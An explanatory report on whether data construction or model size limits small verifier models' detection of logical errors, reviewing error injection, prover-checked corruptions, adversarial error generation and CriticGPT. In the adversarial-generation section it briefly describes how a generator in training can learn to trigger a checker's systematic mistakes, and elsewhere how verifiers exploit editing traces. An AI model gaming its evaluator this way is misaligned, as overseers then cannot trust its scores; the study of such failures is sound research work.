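# Small verifier models as judges of reasoning: does data construction or model size limit the detection of logical errors?

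## What a verifier model does and what the claim about data says

A verifier model is a language model that reads a question and an answer and judges whether the answer is sound. The answer usually comes from another language model and often includes the reasoning that led to the result. Developers use verifiers to score models on benchmarks, to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The wider practice of using a large language model (LLM) to evaluate answers is called "LLM-as-a-judge". A judge model replaces human annotators at low cost. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that these models make systematic errors, yet many evaluation pipelines treat their verdicts as ground truth.

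Small verifiers accept many flawed arguments. This may be because they have too few parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, or because developers train and test them on poor examples.

The simplest verifier is a general-purpose model with no special training. It receives a prompt containing the question, the answer and an instruction to reply "correct" or "incorrect", and sometimes works through the problem itself before replying. The alternative is to take a pretrained model, called the backbone, and train it further on labeled answers. This approach goes back at least to 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers for school mathematics. The labels can come from people or from a larger model. Training a small model on a larger one's labels or explanations is called distillation. Some verifiers, called critics, also describe the errors they find, while process reward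 models score each step of a solution rather than only the end.

"Small" has no agreed size limit. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) call models with 20 to 122 billion parameters "smaller" because they compare them with the largest commercial systems. Small verifiers are useful mostly because they save money. Chen and colleagues paid about $13 to have GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, judge a test set of roughly 6,000 answers, and a reinforcement-learning run can need far more verdicts.

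### Matching an answer and checking an argument

Two different jobs share the name "verification". In answer matching, the verifier has the correct answer in front of it and only has to decide whether the response arrives at it. Chen and colleagues write this as

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

where q is the question, r the response and a the reference answer. The function ε extracts the final answer from the response, and ψ returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 if it is not. The job is harder than it looks, since "one hundred" must match "100" and a fraction must match its decimal form. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, built models for the same job, which they call outcome verification, and left proof questions out of their test set.

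The verifier's other job is error detection, which means judging whether an argument holds, usually without a reference. A solution that reaches the right number through a broken step should pass an answer matcher but fail an error detector. The difference matters in practice. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of tool-using agents, where one bad intermediate step can spoil later behaviour even if the final answer is right.

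A model asked to detect errors in reasoning may in practice judge the final answer instead. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests for this with 720 correctly answered solutions and four damaged copies of each. One kind of damage deletes the last quarter of the reasoning but restores the correct final answer, so a verifier that rejects the copy must have used the reasoning. Another replaces the right value with the same wrong number throughout, so the reasoning stays consistent and supports a wrong answer.

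Good results in answer matching are therefore only weak evidence that a model can detect logical errors. They are still useful here because both teams varied model size and thought carefully about data.

### What counts as a logical error

Suppose a passage states that every metal conducts electricity and that the rod in a certain box conducts electricity. A model answering questions about the passage might write any of these sentences:

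- "Graphite does not conduct electricity." This is false, though nothing in the passage contradicts it.
- "The rod is ten centimetres long." This may be true, but the passage gives no support for it.
- "The rod conducts electricity, so it is made of metal." This is a logical error. The rod could be graphite.

Even if somebody opens the box and finds a copper rod, making the conclusion in the last sentence true, the step is still invalid. A logical error is a step that contradicts or does not follow from what precedes it, whether or not its content is true. Hallucination is a broader term for content that is false or unsupported by the given source, and it includes some logical errors. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) treats groundedness and validity as separate criteria and adds that a step can fail several criteria at once. A test that labels answers only as "hallucinated"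 or "not hallucinated" cannot show which kind of failure a verifier caught.

In formal reasoning, a valid step can be defined exactly. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, call a step valid if its conclusion can be derived, under a fixed set of rules, from the initial facts and the earlier steps. A symbolic prover, a program that carries out such derivations, can check this. Proofs in ordinary language have no such test. Naik and colleagues relied on human graders, and on two of their three datasets they counted a proof as correct only if it scored 7 out of 7. A "flawed" proof in their data may contain an invalid inference, an incomplete case analysis or some other gap.

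### Scoring a verifier

The miss rate is the share of flawed answers that the verifier accepts. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it flags as flawed. Either one alone is easy to bring to zero, by rejecting everything or by accepting everything, so researchers often combine them:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − miss rate) + (1 − false-alarm rate)]

Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. If 90 of a test's 100 answers are sound, a verifier that accepts all 100 has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Several studies instead report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of items deserving the label that receive it).

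Studies of verifier models label the same error differently. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, calls an accepted wrong solution a false positive, while Naik and colleagues call an accepted flawed proof a false negative. Both are misses, and both studies find that misses are the main problem. In *SLMJury*, roughly 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were misses. Naik and colleagues found that the smaller models' miss rate was on average 13.3 percentage points higher than that of the frontier models, while the rates of false alarms (rejected correct proofs) differed by 1.1 points. This bias towards acceptance is common but not universal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifiers in reinforcement learning, concludes that the direction of error depends on what the verifier checks and who built it. In Naik and colleagues' experiments, one strict step-by-step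 prompt reduced most models' miss rates to nearly zero, largely by making them reject correct proofs as well.

A verifier can also correctly judge an answer to be wrong but misidentify where it fails. First-error localisation means naming the earliest invalid step in a chain of reasoning, or reporting that there is none. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains that this is difficult because an inconsistency may first become visible well after the step that caused it. Chi and Wang tested models on 100 constructed chains of seven to ten steps. The best model they tried, Gemini 3.1, scored 0.941 at classifying steps as valid or invalid and 0.825 at naming the first invalid one. GPT-4o scored 0.479 and 0.160, respectively.

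### Where the errors come from

Training or testing a verifier requires flawed answers. The errors in a dataset are usually divided by provenance, meaning how they arose, into natural, semi-natural and synthetic. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sets out this division for hallucination benchmarks.

A natural error is one that a model made while doing its ordinary task and that someone labelled afterwards, as in the failed Olympiad proofs that Naik and colleagues used. A semi-natural error is also a genuine model error, but the experimenters set up conditions that made errors likely, for instance by withholding a document that the question depends on. A synthetic error is constructed deliberately. Most synthetic errors in this field are injected errors, which a rule, a model or a person puts into a sound answer. If the builder then selects or optimises the mistake because a given verifier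 misses it, the result is an adversarial error.

Injecting errors lets the builder know where each error is, but the errors may carry traces of the procedure that made them. A verifier can then learn to recognise those traces and remain poor at recognising bad reasoning.

### Three versions of the claim

The mildest version of the claim is that better data helps a small verifier, which can be tested by training the same model on old and new data and comparing scores on the same test. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verifying the Verifiers* for models that check whether a document supports a statement. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 57,000 examples from an existing dataset, then trained it again with 25,200 synthetic examples added, each of which required combining facts from several documents. The score (an F1 averaged over the labels) rose from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench,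 a test of complex reasoning, but only from 80.8 to 81.1 on AggreFact, a collection of simpler cases. Part of the gain could come from the larger training set, but its concentration on complex cases suggests that the kind of example also mattered.

A stronger version of the claim is that better data helps more than additional parameters. Testing it requires training a larger model on the same data and evaluating it on the same test. It also requires specifying how much data work is being compared with how many additional parameters, because a large enough increase in either can make it appear more effective.

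The strongest version of the claim is that model size does not limit the detection of logical errors at all. Evidence for this would show that larger models trained on good data do no better than small ones trained on the same data, on a test hard enough to reveal an improvement. Showing that better data helps, even by a large amount, cannot establish this.

### A worked comparison

The smallest experiment that can address all three versions trains a small and a large model separately on the old and the new data, which gives four verifiers. The numbers below are invented balanced accuracies, in per cent, for these same four verifiers on both tests.

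| Verifier | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, old data | 60 | 58 |
| Small model, new data | 72 | 61 |
| Large model, old data | 68 | 70 |
| Large model, new data | 76 | 75 |

On test A, new data adds 12 points to the small model and 8 to the large one, so the average data effect is 10 points. Size adds 8 points with old data and 4 with new data, an average of 6. The interaction is the difference between the two data effects, 8 − 12 = −4. It is negative because the benefits of new data and extra parameters partly overlap, so having one reduces the benefit of the other. On these figures, new data helps the small model more than extra size does. But the large model still leads by 4 points when both have the new data, so size is still a limit.

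On test B, size matters more than data for the same verifiers. The data effects are 3 and 5 points, an average of 4, while the size effects are 12 and 14 points, an average of 13. The interaction is +2. This reversal from test A could occur if the builders of test A injected errors with the same procedure that produced the new training data, while test B consisted of natural errors from a strong model. Someone who ran only one test would therefore reach a conclusion about data and size that the other test contradicts.

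Many published comparisons cover only two cells, a small model with new data and a large model with old data. On test A, the small model scores 72 and the large model scores 68. The 4-point margin equals the small model's gain from new data (12) minus the gain from size under old data (8). Concluding that size does not matter would also require knowing how the large model performs with the new data, which this comparison does not show.

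Real results also show that the effect of model size depends on the test. On mathematics questions from Chen and colleagues' regular test set, their 0.5-billion-parameter verifier reached an F1 of 93.7% and their 32-billion-parameter one 95.9%, a gap of about 2 points. On a second set, with questions from unfamiliar benchmarks and some answers from unfamiliar models, the same verifiers scored 80.0% and 90.1%, a gap of about 10 points. *SWE-Lego* (2026), a study of models that repair software, reports a similar pattern for verifiers that choose among attempted repairs. Verifiers of 8 and 30 billion parameters performed about equally on attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model, but the larger verifier did better on attempts by a 32-billion-parameter one. One possible explanation given in the study is that the stronger model's mistakes are subtler.

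Liu and colleagues report results on answer matching for three of the four combinations of model size and training data. Their 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier had an F1 of 79.8% with basic training data. Adding varied formulas and examples aimed at known failures raised this by 3.6 points to 83.4%. The 32-billion version, trained on the same expanded data, reached 87.7%, which is 4.3 points higher. They give no figure for the larger model with basic data, so it is unknown whether the effect of the added data depends on model size.

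### Who makes the claim

The full claim is that small verifiers miss logical errors mainly because of how people made the examples used to train them. This is an interpretation of several studies taken together, and it does not appear in that form in any of the works discussed here. Seo and colleagues state the mild version for fact checking, and others have gone further in neighbouring fields.

The closest explicit statement of the claim concerns reward models, which score answers by how well people would like them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of existing open reward models primarily to their preference data, and say their own results highlight "the importance of data quality relative to the strength of the base models". Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 over seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which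 had 70 billion parameters. This is another two-cell comparison, and the small model scored lower on two of the seven benchmarks, including one where it scored 68.3 against 76.5. When the team trained four sizes of one model family on the same curated data, the average rose with each increase in size, from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion. For preferences, these results refute the strongest version of the claim and lend some support to the milder ones, but they do not test logical errors separately.

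A more radical argument comes from fake-news detection. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used corpus in which no publisher has both true and false articles, so a classifier can score almost perfectly by learning to recognise publishers. The audit compared a simple linear model, which only counts words, with a pretrained transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. The transformer learned this shortcut more strongly, and when publisher no longer predicted truth, it lost 2.5 times as much average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks the cases) as the linear model. Increasing capacity could not have fixed this, because the right rule and the wrong one fit the training data equally well. The same argument would apply to verifiers wherever flawed training examples differ from sound ones in some way besides the flaw, which has to be checked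 for each dataset.

Naik and colleagues also hold that the smaller models have most of the ability they need, but they attribute the remaining shortfall to prompts. They had an AI coding agent search for a set of specialised prompts, called the verifier twelve times per proof, and accepted a proof if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one set of Olympiad proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter model from 75.5% to 85.2% without further training. That was level with or above the frontier models, which had only a single prompt. A small verifier's low score can therefore result from how it was prompted, and an experiment that varies only data and size will not reveal this.

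## Making training errors by editing sound reasoning

Developers can easily make flawed reasoning by taking a sound argument and breaking one of its steps. They then know where each error is, and they can produce rare kinds of error as often as common ones, whereas the mix of natural errors depends on the models that made them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of how well people spot mistakes in model reasoning, injected errors because natural ones are hard to control. Each of its 42 altered traces contained one intended error, which the researchers checked by hand.

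### The procedure

Error injection begins with a chain of reasoning that the builder has verified, because published datasets contain faulty examples. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) built training data for a verifier that checks answers combining facts from several passages. They had a language model look for a path from the passages to the official answer, and in 3–14% of cases, depending on the dataset, it found none. One official answer gave Lebanon as the nationality of a film director whom the passage described as Palestinian. Kwon and colleagues dropped these cases, since an error in a supposedly sound chain would put a wrong label on everything made from it.

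The builder then picks a step to damage, usually only one. *CECOR* (2026), a method for making false claims that a model learns to correct, changes only one step because several errors could interact and make the claim incoherent. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used one to four errors at random positions to elicit self-correction, without success. The choice of position matters because it can affect how easily a judge detects the error. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a test of judge models on edited reasoning, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caught more errors towards the end of a chain than near its start.

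The next steps are to choose a type of error and rewrite the reasoning. A simple program can swap a number or negate a sentence, but such edits are too crude in some domains. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test built from computer-checkable proofs, used Claude Opus 4.5 to write the errors because it takes some understanding of a proof to change its meaning rather than just break its syntax. Kwon and colleagues had a 120-billion-parameter model write about 7,600 flawed versions of 3,900 sound reasoning chains, each with a diagnosis and advice on how to repair the step. The group then trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier on the result.

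Changing one step can also make it inconsistent with the steps that follow. Suppose step 3 of a calculation originally gave 12 and the builder changes it to 15. If step 4 still uses 12, a verifier can catch the mismatch without understanding why step 3 is wrong. Recomputing the later steps from 15 removes that clue.

Finally, the labels need checking, because an edit can leave a step valid or produce a different error from the one intended. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors of a named type and Gemini 2.5 Pro to check that each result looked plausible, was wrong, and contained the intended type of error. For *MPBench* (2025), three people reviewed 300 sampled items and agreed more than 95% of the time. These checks rely on judgement, and a model that checks labels may have the same weaknesses as the verifiers it helps to train.

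### Using a prover to check the error

Chi and Wang avoid much of this difficulty by working in formal logic first and translating into English afterwards. Each of their training items is a tuple

(G, C⁺, C⁻, k, e)

where G is the goal to establish, C⁺ the correct chain, C⁻ the corrupted chain, k the position of the first error and e its type. Writing sₜ for step t, and Pₖ for the prefix (the initial facts together with all steps before k), they require that:

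- for t < k, the two chains have identical steps, sₜ⁻ = sₜ⁺
- at k, the corrupted step sₖ⁻ is invalid given Pₖ, in the way that e specifies
- for t > k, the steps of C⁻ follow from the corrupted state.

To build C⁺, their program works backwards from the goal, choosing rules that would yield it and then rules that would yield those rules' premises. A symbolic prover confirms each step. The rule used at step k limits which errors are possible there. For example, "exactly one of A and B holds" can be misread as "at least one holds", but this error doesn't apply to a rule of the form "if A then B".

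Seven of the eleven error types concern truth values, such as confusing "and" with "or" or ignoring one condition in a compound premise. For these, the prover tests whether the corrupted conclusion is derivable from Pₖ, and the program discards the example if it is. The other four are structural: a reversed rule, a missing prerequisite, circular support and a needless repetition. Their conclusions may be compatible with the facts, so the program instead checks whether the step violates the direction of the rule, the order of dependence or the ban on cycles.

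An invented example about a cellar shows why the second kind of check is necessary. The switch is on, the goal is to establish that the valve closes, and there are six rules:

1. If the switch is on, the pump runs.
2. If the pump runs, the floor is wet.
3. If the floor is wet, the alarm sounds.
4. If the alarm sounds, the valve closes.
5. If the pipe leaks, the floor is wet.
6. If the pipe leaks, the valve closes.

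| Step | Correct chain | Corrupted chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The switch is on, so the pump runs. | The switch is on, so the pump runs. |
| 2 | The pump runs, so the floor is wet. | The pump runs, so the floor is wet. |
| 3 | The floor is wet, so the alarm sounds. | The floor is wet, so the pipe leaks. |
| 4 | The alarm sounds, so the valve closes. | The pipe leaks, so the valve closes. |

Here k = 3, and e is a reversed rule, because the corrupted step applies rule 5 backwards. Step 4 is also new, because it follows by rule 6 from the false belief about the pipe. In training, Chi and Wang label the first bad step and every step after it as invalid. The corrupted chain still reaches the right conclusion.

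With these six rules, nothing implies a leak, so the derivability test would also have caught the error. But suppose the pressure gauge reads zero and, under a seventh rule, a zero reading implies that the pipe leaks. Now "the pipe leaks" is derivable from the prefix, so the derivability test would discard the example. Step 3 is still a fallacy, since it infers the leak from the wet floor without using the gauge reading, and the direction check keeps the example.

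The structural labels are less clear-cut in other cases. In one of Chi and Wang's examples, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the corrupted chain omits the step that he makes animal-shaped pastries and goes straight to the conclusion that this fact supports. The missing fact follows from what the chain already contains, so the conclusion does too, and the chain ends with the correct answer. Many readers would call that a skipped line. Needless repetitions, which make up 6% of the 20,000 training examples, also follow from what precedes them. Neither this omission nor a needless repetition is a logical error, if that means a step that doesn't follow, so a verifier trained on such examples learns a stricter standard of presentation along with the logic.

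### What the prover-checked data achieved

Chi and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B as process reward models on this material. In their main test, Best-of-8, an untrained model writes eight solutions to each problem, the verifier scores every step, and the solution whose weakest step scores highest becomes the answer. Across seven reasoning datasets, the average score rose from 0.528 when the untrained Llama chose the answer to 0.591 when the trained one did. For Qwen, it rose from 0.567 to 0.615. A version of Qwen already adapted to mathematics reached 0.610, so the advantage over existing training data was very small with this model.

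Majority voting, which takes the most common of the eight answers, needs no verifier. It averaged 0.540 with Qwen, well below the trained verifier. For Llama, Chi and Wang report an average of 0.574, but the seven voting scores they list average 0.609, which would beat their verifier. One of those scores is also higher than the share of problems on which any of the eight answers was right, which is impossible. It is therefore unclear whether the Llama verifier improves on majority voting.

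ProcessBench tests error detection more directly than choosing among solutions does. It is a set of model-written mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.1 before training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. The rise suggests that the logic examples also taught the model something about mathematical reasoning, but 19.2 is still a poor score.

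Chi and Wang tested only large general-purpose models on first-error localisation, even though they used first-error accuracy on held-out data to pick their best training checkpoint. GPT-5 scored 0.575 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.103, both well behind Gemini 3.1. Including a trained small model would have shown whether good data can raise an 8-billion-parameter verifier to the level of much larger ones.

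Exact labels can also come from planning problems, in which a program must use permitted actions to get from a starting state to a goal, for instance by restacking blocks. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) sampled random actions at each point along an optimal plan. A planner graded every action on a five-level scale, from 0 for an impossible move to 1 for one that belongs to an optimal plan. This produced about 985,000 labelled steps. Pisano and Navigli added the steps to existing mathematical training data because the steps were worded from templates and did not read like ordinary model reasoning.

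The benefit depended heavily on the verifier's earlier training data. The extra data raised the ProcessBench score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier trained on Math-Shepherd, which has rough automatic labels, from 30.4 to 44.0. The same backbone trained on PRM800K, which has human labels, went from 60.6 to 62.9, and a strong existing verifier of that size gained almost nothing (73.5 to 73.6). In the PRM800K case, accuracy on flawed solutions rose in all four parts of the test, but accuracy on sound solutions fell in the three harder parts, so some of the improvement came from the verifier reporting errors more often. Pisano and Navigli give good evidence that precise constructed labels can make up for poor ones, but much less evidence that such labels improve a verifier whose data was already good.

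### Letting a language model invent the errors

Formal rules cover only a small part of what people ask models to reason about. For everything else, the obvious method is to give a language model a correct solution and ask it to introduce a mistake. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) develops SCRIT, a system that trains critics for mathematics and science, and compares this method with two others.

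All three methods used the same problems and solutions and the same backbone, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which wrote its own training critiques. In bug injection, the model put an error into a correct solution and then criticised the result. In the direct method, it criticised another model's solution without help. In the contrastive method, it studied a correct reference solution before criticising the other model's solution. The model had the reference only while writing training data, and the finished critic worked without it.

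Tang and colleagues measured how often a critique led to a correct solution (correction accuracy) and how well the critic found the first error (an F1 score that also required a successful correction). Before training, the model had a correction accuracy of 53.0% and an F1 score of 37.8. With up to 170,000 contrastive examples it reached 58.3% and 45.1, while the direct method levelled off at about 55.1% and 38.7. Training on injected bugs lowered correction accuracy to 49.0% and gave unstable results on finding errors.

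Their explanation is that the bugs were too simple and too repetitive. Most were basic arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables. In one published example the model misapplied an elementary property of absolute values, and in another it used the wrong price range. Training a critic on such bugs exposes it to few of the mistakes that occur in hard problems. The experiment does not fully isolate this cause, because the contrastive data also differed in containing errors made by other models and in giving the critic a reference solution to guide its comments.

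In the same study, the contrastive method gave an F1 for finding errors of 12.5 at 1.5 billion parameters, 29.9 at 7 billion and 45.1 at 72 billion. Going from 7 to 72 billion added 15.2 points, while replacing direct with contrastive data at 72 billion added 6.4. If each model wrote its own critiques, as the method prescribes, the smaller ones may also have had worse training data, which would exaggerate the effect of size. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that data construction matters more than model size. Tang and colleagues did not try bug injection on the smaller models, so their results don't show whether crude errors hurt those models more or less than the largest one.

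Programmers who build collections of faulty code have run into the same weakness. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes GPT-4 bugs that were labelled in the code itself, with a comment reading "Here is the bug" or a variable whose value is "bug introduction". To fix this, the paper fine-tuned a model to imitate typical human mistakes and had it write only the change, not the whole program. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which injects bugs into machine-learning code, rates their realism on a five-point scale, from obvious sabotage with invented comments to justify it up to mistakes an honest engineer might make, such as returning the order in which items sort when the task needs their ranks.

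So a model can write convincing errors, at least sometimes, and giving it a pattern to follow helps. For one of its strategies, *FormalRewardBench* had Claude sort the real failures of theorem-proving models into categories and then write new errors of those kinds.

### Inserting errors from a fixed list

In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) used a list of error types to control what the model wrote. Their verifiers check answers about company finances against a source document and correct them. The six types are wrong times, wrong numbers, wrong entities, wrong relations (such as "increased" for "decreased"), contradictions and unverifiable statements. Most of these are hallucinations in the broad sense. Contradictions come closest to logical errors, since they include conflicts between one part of an answer and another.

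A language model inserts errors into a correct answer and surrounds each with tags that record the error type, the new text and the original text. A program then checks for faulty edits. It can repair a wrong type label or an "edit" that changed nothing, but it discards examples with badly nested tags or with changes outside the tags. The program then strips the tags to produce the flawed answer and reverses them to produce the correction that the verifier must learn. In a trial on ten examples, the six candidate models made between one and seven unrepairable edits each. Tan and colleagues used three of the most reliable models so that no single model's error patterns would dominate. They also drew error types at random and inserted more errors into longer passages.

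They trained models of two sizes on two amounts of data. The figures below are F1 scores for deciding whether an answer contains any error.

| Verifier | 8,000 examples | 36,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | not tested | 89.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | not tested | 91.1 |

The two Phi models, one small and one large, were each tested with less and more training data, but the comparison does not vary how the data was made. More data added 4.5 points to the small model's score and 0.8 to the large one's. The large model led by 12.9 points with less data and 9.2 with more. On contradictions alone, extra data helped the small model much more, raising its score from 70.4 to 84.1, while the large model stayed at about 95. This reduced the gap between them from 24.6 points to 10.2. In the Qwen family, the larger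 model led by only 1.4 points on the overall decision, so the effect of size varies a great deal between families.

These scores make the verifiers look better than they are. About two thirds of the training examples contained errors, and if the test had the same mix, a verifier that flagged every answer would score about 81. OpenAI's o3, with no special training, scored 90.3. Tan and colleagues also tested only on synthetic errors, and for the financial verifiers, those errors were made by the same process as the training data. A high score could therefore reflect familiarity with the editing process as well as an ability to find mistakes.

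### Traces of the edit

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of such traces. Its dataset tests whether a model's reply agrees with the output of an external tool, such as a search engine or a currency converter. In one class of error, the model offers to do something for which no tool is available. The paper reports that 99% of the examples in this class ended with the same "Would you like..." formula. A verifier could have learned to spot the phrase without checking the list of tools.

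Ivanov and colleagues found a second sign of editing in the length of the replies. Unsupported additions made some flawed answers longer than sound ones, and omissions made others shorter, so length alone was enough to identify two of the four error classes. This happened even though they had made each synthetic example with a single defined edit and avoided asking a model for a "hallucinated answer" in free form, which changes the style as well as the content.

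To remove the first trace, they reworded the formula in various ways and put the same kinds of offer into correct replies, adding the necessary tool to the list each time. To remove the second, they made "clean twins," which keep the answer word for word but change the context until the answer is right, for instance by adding the missing support to the tool's output. The same text then appears under both labels, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart only by checking the context. The method should work for logical errors too. In the cellar example, adding the rule "if the floor is wet, the pipe leaks" would make the corrupted third step valid without changing its wording.

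Chi and Wang addressed the problem by giving both chains the same background story and the same sentence for each fact. They also banned words such as "wrong", "unsupported" and "assumes" from the corrupted steps. However, their instructions still call for only the correct steps to explain why the conclusion fits the facts. This difference could partly reveal the label, and they report no test of whether a classifier could guess the verdict from the wording alone.

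However, a verifier does not necessarily learn to use a trace in its training data. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) audited synthetic material for reinforcement learning and found a statistical signal that a classifier could detect, but training on the material did not measurably change how much models relied on that signal. The paper recommends training on altered data before concluding that a trace does harm. But it studied models that learn to answer questions, and the risk is probably greater for verifiers, because their training directly rewards using any feature that separates flawed answers from sound ones.

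### Small edits and single errors

Removing every trace of the editing would still leave a narrow range of errors. Three confusions among "and", "or", "exactly one of" and "equivalent" account for 54% of the examples in Chi and Wang's training set, even after Chi and Wang reduced the most frequent types. They acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors that models make in open-ended reasoning.

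Edits also tend to be small. Of the 450 altered steps in *C2-Faith*, 408 were at least 80% similar to the original text. Judges caught 91–95% of these, depending on the kind of edit, but only 81% of the 37 steps that had changed more. They caught all five of the most heavily rewritten steps. These last two groups are so small that the pattern is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the idea that a light edit to one number or operator is easy to detect.

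Injecting one error into an otherwise sound chain gives the verifier a clean example of where reasoning first fails, but it also leaves out other kinds of failure. A model that has misunderstood a problem may make several related mistakes, or set up the whole solution wrongly from the first line. Kwon and colleagues expected their synthetic errors to miss some of the errors that occur in use, so they trained a first verifier, looked at where it failed, and had the larger model label 848 more cases of those kinds. These cases added about 8% to the training set, and with them the question-answering systems that relied on the verifier gained another 2.9 percentage points in accuracy on average.

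## Generating errors that a verifier misses

Adversarial error generation extends Kwon and colleagues' single round of looking for a verifier's failures into repeated rounds. In each round, a generator, which may be a person or a model, inserts errors into sound reasoning and receives a reward when the verifier accepts the result. The verifier then trains on these errors, and the generator searches for new ones. If this works, the errors become harder to detect as the verifier improves, unlike those in a fixed set.

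### The two-player objective

Let s be a sound piece of reasoning, G the generator with parameters θ, and V the verifier with parameters φ. Write y(x) = 1 if x is sound and y(x) = 0 if it is flawed. A simple version of the game is

min over φ, max over θ: Pr[V accepts G(s)] + Pr[V flags s]

subject to y(G(s)) = 0.

The first probability is the miss rate on generated errors, and the second is the false-alarm rate on the originals. The generator can affect only the miss rate, while the verifier has to keep both low. Balanced accuracy is one minus half the sum of the two rates, so the verifier maximises its balanced accuracy against the worst errors the generator can produce.

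The constraint requires every altered step to be actually wrong. Without it, the generator can simply reword a step and keep its meaning. A good verifier accepts the reworded step, which earns the generator a reward, and training then teaches the verifier to flag sound reasoning.

Even occasional failures of the constraint do damage, because the game selects for them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10 of every 100 altered steps are still sound by accident. The verifier accepts 9 of those 10 and also misses 18 of the 90 real errors. All 27 accepted steps go into training as "errors", and a third of them have the wrong label. If the verifier improves until it misses only 5% of the real errors, or 4.5 per 100 steps, two thirds of the accepted steps have the wrong label. In general, the mislabelled share is

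εa / (εa + (1 − ε)m)

where ε is the share of altered steps that are still sound, a the rate at which the verifier accepts sound steps, and m its miss rate. As m falls towards zero, the share approaches 100%. A better verifier therefore needs a more accurate check on its training errors.

The kind of mistakes the check makes also matters. *Checking the Checkers* distinguishes random mistakes from systematic ones, which depend on a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model in training can learn to trigger a systematic mistake but not a random one. For example, if a check always marks unusual notation as an error, a generator can learn to use that notation while leaving the reasoning intact.

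### CriticGPT

In an early and influential test of this approach, people generated the errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes parts of the code and comments on what is wrong with them. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the paper gives their size only as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

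Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They were also supposed to confirm that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule was lenient, since a bug still counted if the critic caught it twice, and OpenAI did not strictly enforce it. Even so, the bugs became noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find. OpenAI updated the contractors' critic twice during the work, so the contractors worked against only a few versions of it.

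The same contractor then ranked their own description of the bug alongside three model-written critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. A search procedure could combine and select among 28 sampled critiques, balancing thoroughness against the number of invented problems.

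CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics at several scales to compare the effect of CriticGPT's training with that of model size. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs. Extending the trend for ordinary ChatGPT, the researchers estimated that it would need about 30 times the pretraining compute to match CriticGPT run without its search procedure.

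This is one of the few direct estimates of how much scale specialised training can replace, but its support is narrow. McAleese and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and it holds for held-out bugs that contractors inserted in the same way as the training bugs. Developers usually spend part of any extra compute on more training text, so a model trained with thirty times the compute would usually have less than thirty times the parameters. The estimate also covers the whole critic-training process, including the rankings and the reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the value of adversarial bugs.

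Another experiment trained critics only on rankings for code without inserted bugs. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs in an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of human raters. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the known bugs helped because they gave contractors something definite to agree on. Without a reference bug, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, and the reward model learned from noisier rankings. If so, easy inserted bugs might have helped too. The paper does not test a critic trained on inserted bugs that contractors had not checked against a model, so it cannot separate the benefit of hard bugs from that of known ones.

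#### Results on natural bugs

For natural errors, OpenAI used bugs that a contractor had already caught in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. These bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier to spot, as expected given that someone had already found them.

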